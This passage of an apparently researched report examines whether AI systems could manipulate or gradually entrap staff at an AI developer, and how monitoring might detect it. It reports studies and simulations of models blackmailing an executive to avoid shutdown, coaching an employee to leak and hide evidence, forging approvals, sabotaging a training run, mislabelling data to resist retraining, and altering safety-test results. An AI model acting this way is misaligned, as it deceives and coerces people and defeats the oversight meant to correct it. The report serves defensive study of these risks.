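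It would also be harder for the employee to recognise an approach from the company's own model. King recommends training staff to report suspicious contacts, and a car salesman asking about credit records would seem odd, but talking to the model is part of the job. Staff would have to judge the request itself, not who made it, and familiarity with the model might make that harder. One branch manager in the fraud study refused to sell customers' details to a friend of his father's, then agreed after his father persuaded him.

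The employer would have a large advantage over the banks whose tellers were bribed, because it could keep a complete record of what the system and the employee said to each other. But the FBI had a complete record of Hanssen's searches, and it was of no use while nobody read it. The trust trap could apply to the system as well as the employee, since months of good work would give managers a reason to check both less. If the same system helped to review the logs, as the tax office employee helped to design the computer system that should have exposed her, a lack of findings would be even weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

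Dismissing the insider would not solve the problem either. The credit-reporting company could dismiss five employees and bar the salesman from the building, but an AI developer that dismissed a compromised engineer would still be running the system that had compromised her, and her replacement would work with it too.

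## How far can AI systems influence the people who use them?

A company's own model could act as a handler only if it can change what people believe and do. Trials from 2025 and 2026 show that, in a single text conversation, models can shift opinions more than expert human persuaders can, and that models can get people to take small actions such as signing a petition. Most of the shift in opinion fades within months. Few researchers have followed people through weeks of contact with an AI system, and none of their trials ended with a participant doing something that could get them fired.

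### Changing opinions in one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved 8.3 points further than in a control group. When they told the models to use facts and evidence, the difference was 10.6 points. For one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

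It is less clear how much a model gains from knowing whom it is talking to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people each debate either a person or GPT-4 in a short online exchange. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, the odds that they would agree with it more after the debate were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested far more people, found that personal details added only 0.4 points on average. Neither team tested a model that had anything like the months of conversation with one person that it could draw on with an employee.

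Models have since outperformed professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with members of the public, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers.

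The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants were also bad at spotting errors. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. An engineer can check many of a model's claims by running the code, but it is harder to check a claim that some safeguard isn't worth the trouble.

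In a separate contest, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with a model or a fundraiser. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. The figures below are differences from a control conversation.

| Outcome | Just after the conversation | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions, after talking with a model | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
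| Opinions, after talking with a person | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Donations, after talking with a model | 21.3 per cent of the bonus | No detectable effect |
| Donations, after talking with a fundraiser | 6.6 per cent of the bonus | No detectable effect |

The follow-up on opinions came 5 to 10 months after the conversation, and the follow-up on donations came about four and a half months after. A handler who got only one conversation would have to use its effect before it faded, while a model that an employee consults every day could repeat its argument before then. But these trials don't show whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or whether people tire of the argument.

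### Getting people to act

Changing an employee's opinion affects oversight only if someone acts on that opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

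The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but got extra signatures mainly from people who already did. If that pattern holds at an AI developer, it would be easier for a model to get an engineer who already dislikes a safeguard to act against it than to win over a colleague who values it.

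The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. One was escalating commitment, which is close to the foot-in-the-door effect. It raised signing by 20.6 points, and the effects of the eight strategies ranged from 16.2 to 23.7. Small steps were therefore not unusually effective here, though seven minutes gave them very little time to work.

Models can also steer a choice that people care little about. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books, one of which was sponsored. The sponsored book would get 20 per cent of choices by chance. It got 22.4 per cent in the least effective arrangement, and 61.1 per cent when a chatbot promoted it in conversation. An engineer choosing between two software tools that both look adequate may be just as easy to steer, and would probably have no reason to think about the choice afterwards.

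People have also reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it, in an experiment by Luettgau and others cited in *Tailored to you* (2026). They believed they were acting in their own interest, but an employee who breaks a rule for a model may not believe that.

### Getting people to disclose personal information

Human handlers learn about a person's debts and grievances before they propose anything. Chatbots can collect such information too. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, some of whom talked to chatbots with hidden instructions to draw out personal details. These chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary ones did. The most effective took a social approach, which also kept people's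 sense of risk low.

Whether people open up more over time depends on the chatbot and the subject. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which people had seven five-minute chats over three weeks and disclosed less as time went on. That chatbot was far cruder than current models.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked with a newer model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. On average, they rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100. In the first week, people who discussed emotional subjects scored 4 points higher than people who discussed politics, and in the fourth week they scored 9 points higher. The researchers measured comfort rather than what people revealed.

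An engineer who never discusses her private life with a coding agent would still reveal a good deal through ordinary work, such as which deadlines worry her, which colleagues she avoids and which checks she finds pointless.

### Flattery and poor judgement

Models agree with people more readily than other people do. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work, the models endorsed them 47 per cent of the time on average.

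The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a critical one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering model felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of them apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with three-quarters after criticism. Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much.

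Of all the research on AI influence, this study most closely resembles the situation of an employee deciding whether to own up. If a model tells an engineer that lending out her credential was reasonable, it could make her less likely to report it, even if neither of them mentions reporting. These figures may overstate the effect of flattery, because the comparison group heard disapproval rather than neutral advice, and the criticism may have made some people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own.

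Serious cases seem to be rare in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. There were signs in about one in 5,600 that a user had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The second figure is probably an undercount, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

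Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than usual. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who are happy with a model are getting good advice from it.

### Weeks of contact

Gradual entrapment would take weeks or months, and researchers have rarely studied influence over periods that long. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, notes that nearly all experiments measured persuasion immediately after exposure.

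In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a warm version of the model that sought a relationship and gave others a cold one. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same period they grew more attached, becoming sadder about the conversations ending. Yet warmth raised reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by less than 3 points out of 100.

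In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or to none. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering model were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral model.

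Study participants spent as much time with other people as before. A decline could matter to an employer because a colleague is often best placed to say that a request looks wrong. Participants felt better understood by the model as the weeks passed, but did not become more certain of their views or more inclined to act on its advice.

A third trial provides even less evidence that influence builds up. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that Fang and others randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have been so before the trial.

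Perhaps half a dozen trials have followed users of modern chatbots for several weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) is unusual in dealing with persuasion. Its data come from Italian adults who each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks. Most of the other trials concern companionship or personal advice. No model in any of these trials led people step by step towards something they would have refused at the start.

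### Cheating through a machine

A person can get an AI system to do something dishonest without asking for it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five stayed honest when they handed the reporting to a machine and set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

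The researchers also had people write instructions for either a human agent or a language model. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not end it.

Advice can have a similar effect. Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave 1,572 people advice before a task in which they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty led people to lie more, whether a person or an AI system had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make people more honest. Knowing that the advice came from an AI system did not change its effect.

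These results suggest how an employee might take a first improper step without being persuaded to. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to get a release through its checks by Friday, and the agent skips one of them. She didn't ask for this, but she set the goal and benefited from the result, so she may feel partly to blame and be reluctant to mention it. The experiments involved only small sums, though, and participants didn't have to explain themselves to a colleague afterwards.

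### How developers test for manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance through false urgency or by playing on fear. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, or read a set of cards that favoured one side. They then chose whether to act, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on their chosen investment.

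The model always had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies in the first version contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 per cent in the second. Yet the first version was often no more effective than the second, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's beliefs. A developer that counted manipulative phrases would therefore learn little about its model's influence.

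Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where in one comparison it did worse than the cards. A good result in one setting is weak evidence about another, and a software team is very different from all three settings.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which the company promises extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The company reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. The published definition does not quantify "substantially". It also concerns people misusing a model, whereas this report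 concerns a model that manipulates its developer's staff for its own ends.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, preferring to address it through rules on how people may use its models. Much of the public evidence now comes from AISI, whose researchers worked on all three large persuasion studies and the four-week trial of warm and cold models.

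Developers have run tests in which models blackmailed fictional employees. These tests measure what a model attempts, but not whether a real person would give in. No developer appears to have published a test of how far its model can influence its own staff.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

At least one employee of an AI developer has broken his employer's rules because of what he believed about a model. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 to see whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, and in April 2022 he put his case to Google's managers, who rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent the model and spoke to staff of a congressional committee about what he saw as unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on paid leave that June for breaking confidentiality rules. He then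 went public in *The Washington Post* and published a transcript of his conversations with the model, and Google dismissed him in July.

Lemoine was a sincere advocate, not a compromised employee. He told his managers what he believed before telling anyone else, and he seems to have felt no need to hide it. He did not go from small breaches to large ones because he was afraid to admit the first. The case also does not show that LaMDA was sentient, had a goal of its own or set out to recruit him.

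Lemoine's case is also weak evidence of how common such beliefs are. He said that his religious convictions had shaped his view. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. LaMDA was much weaker than current models, though, so staff may respond differently now. Still, Lemoine trusted what the model told him about itself even though he was an engineer whose job was to test it.

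### From a changed opinion to a breach of duty

No one in the persuasion trials gave up more than a few pounds. As with the foot-in-the-door studies, the results may not apply to a serious breach, so a 20-point rise in petition signing does not imply a 20-point rise in willingness to disable a safeguard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation raises petition signing from 40 to 60 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. If one employee in 1,000 would commit a serious breach when asked, the same multiplier would raise that to just over two in 1,000. Nobody knows whether the multiplier would carry over from petitions to breaches. It could be larger after months of working together, or close to one when the employee could lose their job.

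The evidence is more worrying in the case of unwitting helpers and sincere advocates. Accepting a slanted recommendation is not much harder than choosing a sponsored book, and an advocate only has to change an opinion and express the new one.

Technical staff might be harder to influence than the public. In the contest with human persuaders, the models led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among people who knew more. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations about software development, compared with about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle. But they looked for distorted beliefs and surrendered personal values, and screened out purely technical work at the start, so they might not have counted an engineer who wrongly trusted a summary of a code change.

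There is also some evidence that familiarity makes people easier to influence. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery did more to convince people they were in the right if they already had a positive attitude to AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have turned to it for company or emotional support. Neither finding is about engineers, and the second may only mean that people who like AI use it for more things.

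A developer could test this directly on its own staff, with their consent, by inserting misleading AI-written summaries into routine code reviews and counting how many the reviewers approve.

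## How might the steps run between an AI system and a laboratory employee?

No experiment or known case shows how the steps might run, so any account of them has to rely on arguments, simulations and the habits of human handlers. These suggest that the sequence is possible, but also that a misaligned system would often have easier options.

### Three claims about manipulation

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned system inside an AI company would probably try to manipulate employees, and would probably succeed within a few years unless the company prepared for it. They think the result could be catastrophic. They sort manipulation into three categories. Incentives use bribes or threats to change what an employee stands to gain or lose. Persuasion changes what the employee believes or values, either by giving reasons that seem sound or by playing on emotions and biases. Deception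 gives the employee a false belief through a lie or an omission.

Deception most naturally produces unwitting helpers, persuasion produces sincere advocates, and threats produce compromised employees. Gradual entrapment is harder to match to one end state, because the pressure comes from what the employee has already done and the system may never need to threaten anyone. Dassanayake and colleagues' example of influence that builds up slowly is a research team that comes to see safeguards as obstacles. This is sincere advocacy by a whole team, whose members are not afraid to confess.

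The argument that a system would try to manipulate employees starts from incentives. Almost any goal is easier to pursue without restrictions, so a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to remove them, and employees could help. This shows that manipulation would be useful to such a system, but not that it would be more useful than a technical attack. The evidence of actual behaviour comes partly from a test in which Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of simulated runs, though newer models behave very differently in such tests.

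The evidence that manipulation would work comes mostly from persuasion studies, whose participants had little to lose. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a much more demanding standard. For example, a developer could claim that its model is unable to manipulate staff if it were 99 per cent confident that the model succeeds in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at each task. The developer would need to run about 4,600 attempts at each task with human participants and see no successes. Even then, a model that succeeds one time in 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success if it made 1,000 attempts.

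Published tests fall well short of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an evaluation of how well a version of the model without its usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the people the model tried to influence were simulated and the test seemed too easy to measure differences at that level.

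The potential harm depends on what one employee can do. In the worst case that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, an employee helps the system copy its weights to an outside server, where it can spread and gather resources unsupervised. One compromised engineer could not do this alone at a company where a second person has to approve access to the weights. A slow change in a team's attitudes could do more damage, because several checks might weaken together. The researchers argue that with so much at stake, even a modest chance of success deserves attention. That is reasonable, but it is equally true of technical attacks, so a security team cannot use it to decide how to divide its time between manipulation and technical attacks.

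AI developers seem to spend most of that time on technical attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still doesn't list manipulating an employee among its eight pathways to serious harm. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists all eight and objects that a company can't rule out every risk by checking only the ones it has already thought of. The omission may matter less than it seems, because manipulating an employee would be a means to several of the listed harms, such as an AI system running inside the company without supervision. But a company that looks only for technical means could miss this kind of manipulation.

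### What the blackmail tests measured

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model managed the company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers had told the model to promote American interests, while the company was moving towards a global outlook. In another, they gave it no goal, and its replacement would do the same job better. They ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted blackmail, for some of the 16 models.

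| Model | Assigned goal under threat, and facing replacement | Facing replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

The researchers had deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody above him was reachable and that his likely successors agreed with him. The prompts also put many important facts, including the affair, side by side, which may have suggested that the models were meant to use them. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, none of the models attempted blackmail.

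These rates have since fallen a long way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour largely to a gap in training. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chat and included no examples of a model using tools, so in the blackmail scenario the models relied on what they had learned from general text, including stories about machines that resist being switched off. Training on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut the average rate across three such tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

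A low blackmail rate in tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios built like the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models. A model can also blackmail less often because it recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing that it was being tested.

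The problem persists in newer models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic judged awareness of being tested to have shaped Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, but did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

Outside checks have been small. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models, for a total of 48 runs. No model carried out the harmful act, although a length limit cut off some of the refusals. Each model faced each scenario only six times, and a model that blackmailed 39 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing all six times. The paper also recommends harder and less public scenarios, since models may have learned about the published ones.

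Even the high blackmail rates of 2025 were weak evidence for gradual entrapment. A model could blackmail the executive by sending one message, with a deadline hours or minutes away, using a secret that the researchers had put in front of it. A system trying to entrap an engineer would have to hide its purpose for weeks, remember what she had already agreed to and pass up chances to ask for more. Anthropic judges its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi's summary of the evidence, they are poor at reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving only at chosen moments. He notes, and Anthropic acknowledges, that a model with such abilities might also hide them from the tests.

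For the same reason, the low rates of 2026 are only slightly reassuring. A threat is easy to recognise as wrong, and developers can train a model to refuse to make one. But each step of an entrapment can look like ordinary help, so a model that would never blackmail anyone might still take that step.

### A simulated employee

Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation that comes much closer to stepwise influence. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic, and another AI system played all the staff. The assistant discovered that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. It refused to help hide the evidence and reported this to the company's leadership, who replied that they had reviewed the files and were confident in the result.

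The assistant accepted this at first. Then the model launched, the person in charge of the tests resigned, and the files disappeared. The assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the company's systems blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was frightened but sympathetic. It gave her the evidence, explained which outside channels a human could use, and kept her informed as researchers elsewhere began to ask questions. Jenny said she could lose her career. The assistant warned her of the risks and told her she did not have to act, but it also helped her word a post that would pass for a routine technical question, which she published.

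This has several features of entrapment: a reluctant junior employee, a series of steps that each seem reasonable, and a final act that she wanted to disguise. But the assistant was open with Jenny about what it wanted, and it didn't use her earlier help to pressure her. It was also trying to expose a misleading safety claim, which is nearly the opposite of weakening oversight. Jenny's agreement isn't evidence of how a real researcher would respond, because an AI system played her from a detailed outline.

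Nobody knows how often models do this. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score the coaching automatically, because no single message reveals it. They could count how often a model itself sent confidential material outside the company, which happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. But they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

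Models behaved differently in the same role. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to give Jenny its observations, saying that this would be using her to keep pursuing a matter it had agreed to drop. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist, then told Jenny to delete their conversation and not to admit her involvement. That last instruction comes closest to entrapment, because an employee who follows it has something of her own to hide.

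### An invented case in five stages

Suppose a security officer at an AI developer is investigating why some stored safety-test results no longer match the original runs. Dana, the engineer who maintains the stored results, began using an agent in January to repair failed overnight tests, and it did the job well. By March she was approving its repairs after reading only its summaries.

One night in April, with a release due, she gave the agent permission to edit stored results to correct some mislabelled files. Company rules require two people to approve this, but the software let her go ahead and add the second name later, which she never did. The permission lapsed the next day. A week later she renewed it for another batch of files, and left the renewal off the monthly list of exceptions because an entry would have drawn attention to the first night. In May she noticed that several results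 had changed while the agent had access, but she told nobody.

| Stage | What Dana believes | Rule touched | What a colleague or record would show | What would end the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help | The agent saves her hours of work, which is true | None | Faster repairs and normal usage | Nothing needs to |
| Reliance | The agent knows the test system better than she does | Reviewers must understand what they approve | Very quick approvals, and changes she can't explain when a colleague asks | A second reader, or a manager who asks her to explain a change without the agent |
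| Small departure | The second approval is a formality that can wait until morning | Two people must approve permission to edit results | One name where there should be two | Software that insists on both names, or a colleague who asks about it the next day |
| Undisclosed exception | She will put everything in order after the release | Staff must list every exception | An active permission that is missing from the list | Somebody else comparing the permissions with the list |
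| Silence | The changes may be harmless, and reporting them could cost her job | Staff must report suspected tampering | Altered files, her searches for them, and no report | A way to report that she can afford, or another person finding the changes |

The easiest time for Dana to stop is the morning after the first permission. She has skipped a signature under pressure but concealed nothing, so telling her manager would mean an awkward conversation. A week later, she would also have to explain the missing entry. By May, she would have to explain why she had let an agent edit safety results without approval, hidden it, and then kept quiet. She might well lose more by telling her manager then than she expects to lose by saying nothing.

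Even with every record, the officer might not be able to tell whether the agent intended any of this. The conversation logs would show who first suggested the editing permission and who suggested renewing it. If Dana suggested both, this may be an ordinary lapse by a tired engineer. If the agent did, it may only have been trying to finish the repairs. The altered results would be more informative. Random damage would suggest a faulty repair, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if the changes had all turned failed tests into passes for the agent's own successor.

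The system would not need to have planned anything in January, either. It might have had no interest in the results until April, when Dana already trusted it and was used to approving its work. An AI system would need much less patience than a human handler, because normal work supplies the early stages. However, most engineers who rely on an agent would never reach the later stages. The bribery experiments suggest that many would pull back at the first act they recognised as a breach, and Dana had two clear chances to do so.

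### How an AI system compares with a human handler

An AI system could skip making contact, the part of recruitment that takes a human handler the longest. An intelligence officer may spend months finding somebody with access and inventing a reason to meet. An AI company already gives its engineers its own model and expects them to use it all day, so their frequent conversations with it would not seem odd.

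The system would also have technical authority. Schultz's client had to ask him what Army documents said, but an agent may have more detailed knowledge of a codebase than the engineer who approves its changes, and it often controls how much of the code she sees. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares AI systems that prepare intelligence analysis with Kim Philby, who led the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence while spying for Moscow. Besides stealing secrets, Philby could influence what his colleagues believed about the Soviet Union. An AI system that summarizes a code change has a little of the same influence over what its reviewer believes.

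An AI system could also work on many people at once. A human handler who approaches the wrong person may lose his cover, so he has to choose carefully. An AI system already talks to thousands of employees and could continue with the ones who go along. It may also have learned how handlers work, since its training text probably includes the intelligence literature on recruitment, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out.

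An AI system's biggest handicap may be that it has little to offer an employee. More than half of recent American spies were motivated at least partly by money. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a system could promise an ambitious employee a large reward later, but she would have to believe that a system with no money would eventually get some and keep its promise. It can offer help with her work, but she can get the same help from another copy without doing anything improper. Offering approval may work better. About a third of recent spies acted partly from a wish to please somebody, and people can become attached to a model within weeks.

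A careful handler also avoids leaving a record, whereas an AI developer can log every conversation between its model and its staff. As with Hanssen's searches, though, the logs help only if somebody reads them. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran 141,006 tests in which a model had unintended internet access, and didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

A system may forget what an employee has conceded. In the simulation with Jenny, the researchers reset the assistant's memory to a short summary between days. Such resets would slow an entrapment but may not prevent it, because an agent can often recover the history from elsewhere. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro began with only a brief log and pieced together weeks of disagreement with its team from their chat messages. A developer may also replace the model before the sequence ends.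 Intelligence services deal with staff changes by handing the recruit to another officer, but a new model may not try to continue the entrapment.

Other copies of the same model may not cooperate either. An engineer who is uneasy about a request can open a new conversation and ask another copy for a second opinion. In the scenario with Jenny, Opus 4.7 started from the same situation in 20 runs and sent confidential material outside the company in three of them. A campaign that depended on many separate conversations would probably fail if copies disagreed this often.

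But copies can also act alike without communicating. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When told that accurate labels would help to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent when accurate labels would strengthen the refusals. The copies did not have to agree on a plan, because they shared the values that led them to mislabel. Many people would sympathise with those values, so the result does not show that copies would protect one that was entrapping an engineer. But if all copies shared a hidden goal, a second opinion from another copy would be worth much less to an employee.

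Graves notes one more difference, which favours the employer. A developer can pause its model, copy it, question it thousands of times and partly translate its internal activity into words. Investigators can't examine a human spy's mind this way, and no security service has ever been able to do so with the other side's handler.

### Why would it need her at all?

A capable system might not need to entrap Dana, since it could change the test results itself or get her signature by describing the change misleadingly.

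Another simulation by Lynch and colleagues supports this objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected twice to a planned training run, and the project lead overruled it. In 11 of 20 trials, it then secretly interfered with the run or its records instead of continuing to try to win over a colleague who also had doubts. In a different scenario, it made unauthorised security changes and forged an employee's name as the approver, so it did not need to deceive her into signing.

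These methods tend to fail when somebody asks questions. The project lead in the first simulation asked whether the run had used the approved files, and Gemini admitted that it had not. A forged approval is exposed as soon as anyone asks the person whose name is on it. An unwitting helper would probably be shocked and start looking into what happened. An entrapped employee, however, has her own reasons to say that the change was fine, so she is useful to the system mainly for keeping a change in place after someone starts asking about it.

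Some checks also have no convenient technical way around them. When Claude Mythos 5 needed a stranger to accept malicious code during AISI's cyber exercise, it invented identities to pressure him. The attempt was quick and crude, and it failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models realising they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

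The objection is probably right that a misaligned system would usually do better to act alone or mislead someone than to plan a slow entrapment. But it could end up with a compromised employee without planning to. Dana helped unwittingly until she found the altered results in May, and then her own fear kept her quiet. A system that noticed her silence would know it could ask her for more.

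## What can monitoring detect, and at what cost in false alarms?

Dana's employer had records of almost everything she did, from the permission with one name on it to her searches for the altered files. Records like these could expose a gradual entrapment if someone combined them. But very few employees are likely to be affected, so even an accurate screen of the whole staff would mostly flag innocent people.

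### What a company could watch

Conversations between staff and models are the most informative source for monitoring because they show who first suggested an exception, what reason the model gave, and what it told the employee about the consequences.

Access and approval records show who held a permission, who granted it and what each reviewer signed. Exceptions to procedure, such as a missing second signature or a safeguard left off, are much rarer, so a person might be able to read all of them. Most of this is ordinary security practice. *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012) gives 19 recommendations drawn from CERT's case files, including closer monitoring of users with powerful permissions, controls on system changes, and software that combines logs from different sources.

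They also advise companies to establish a baseline of normal behaviour for devices on their networks, so that anything unusual stands out. A similar baseline for approvals would need care, because a slow change can become part of what counts as normal. By March, Dana normally approved repairs after reading only a summary. Comparing those approvals with January's, or with the written rule, would still have shown the change.

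### Reading a whole working relationship

Each event in Dana's case has an innocent explanation. Engineers approve things quickly when they trust a tool, forget to add a second name, and renew permissions because the work isn't finished. A monitor that judged each message or approval separately would probably flag none of them. A reviewer who saw them in order would notice that the agent had gained more access while Dana was checking less, and that nobody else had looked at the arrangement since April.

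Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is being entrapped, and each of five events is twice as likely in an entrapment as in ordinary work. One event raises the probability of entrapment from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which is too low to justify a closer look. All five multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to about 3 per cent. That would justify a closer look, but the employee is still almost certainly innocent. The calculation assumes that the events are unrelated. If one tight deadline caused all five, they would add little more than one of them would.

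The order of events can be more informative than their number. For example, it would matter a good deal if the agent's requests had grown each time Dana agreed to one, but a reviewer can see that only by reading back through the previous weeks.

Reviewing every working relationship this closely would be expensive and intrusive. A company could instead start with the exceptions, for example by reviewing the history of any permission that somebody has renewed twice, and also review a random sample of relationships where nothing looks wrong. The sample would give it some idea of what the first reviews miss.

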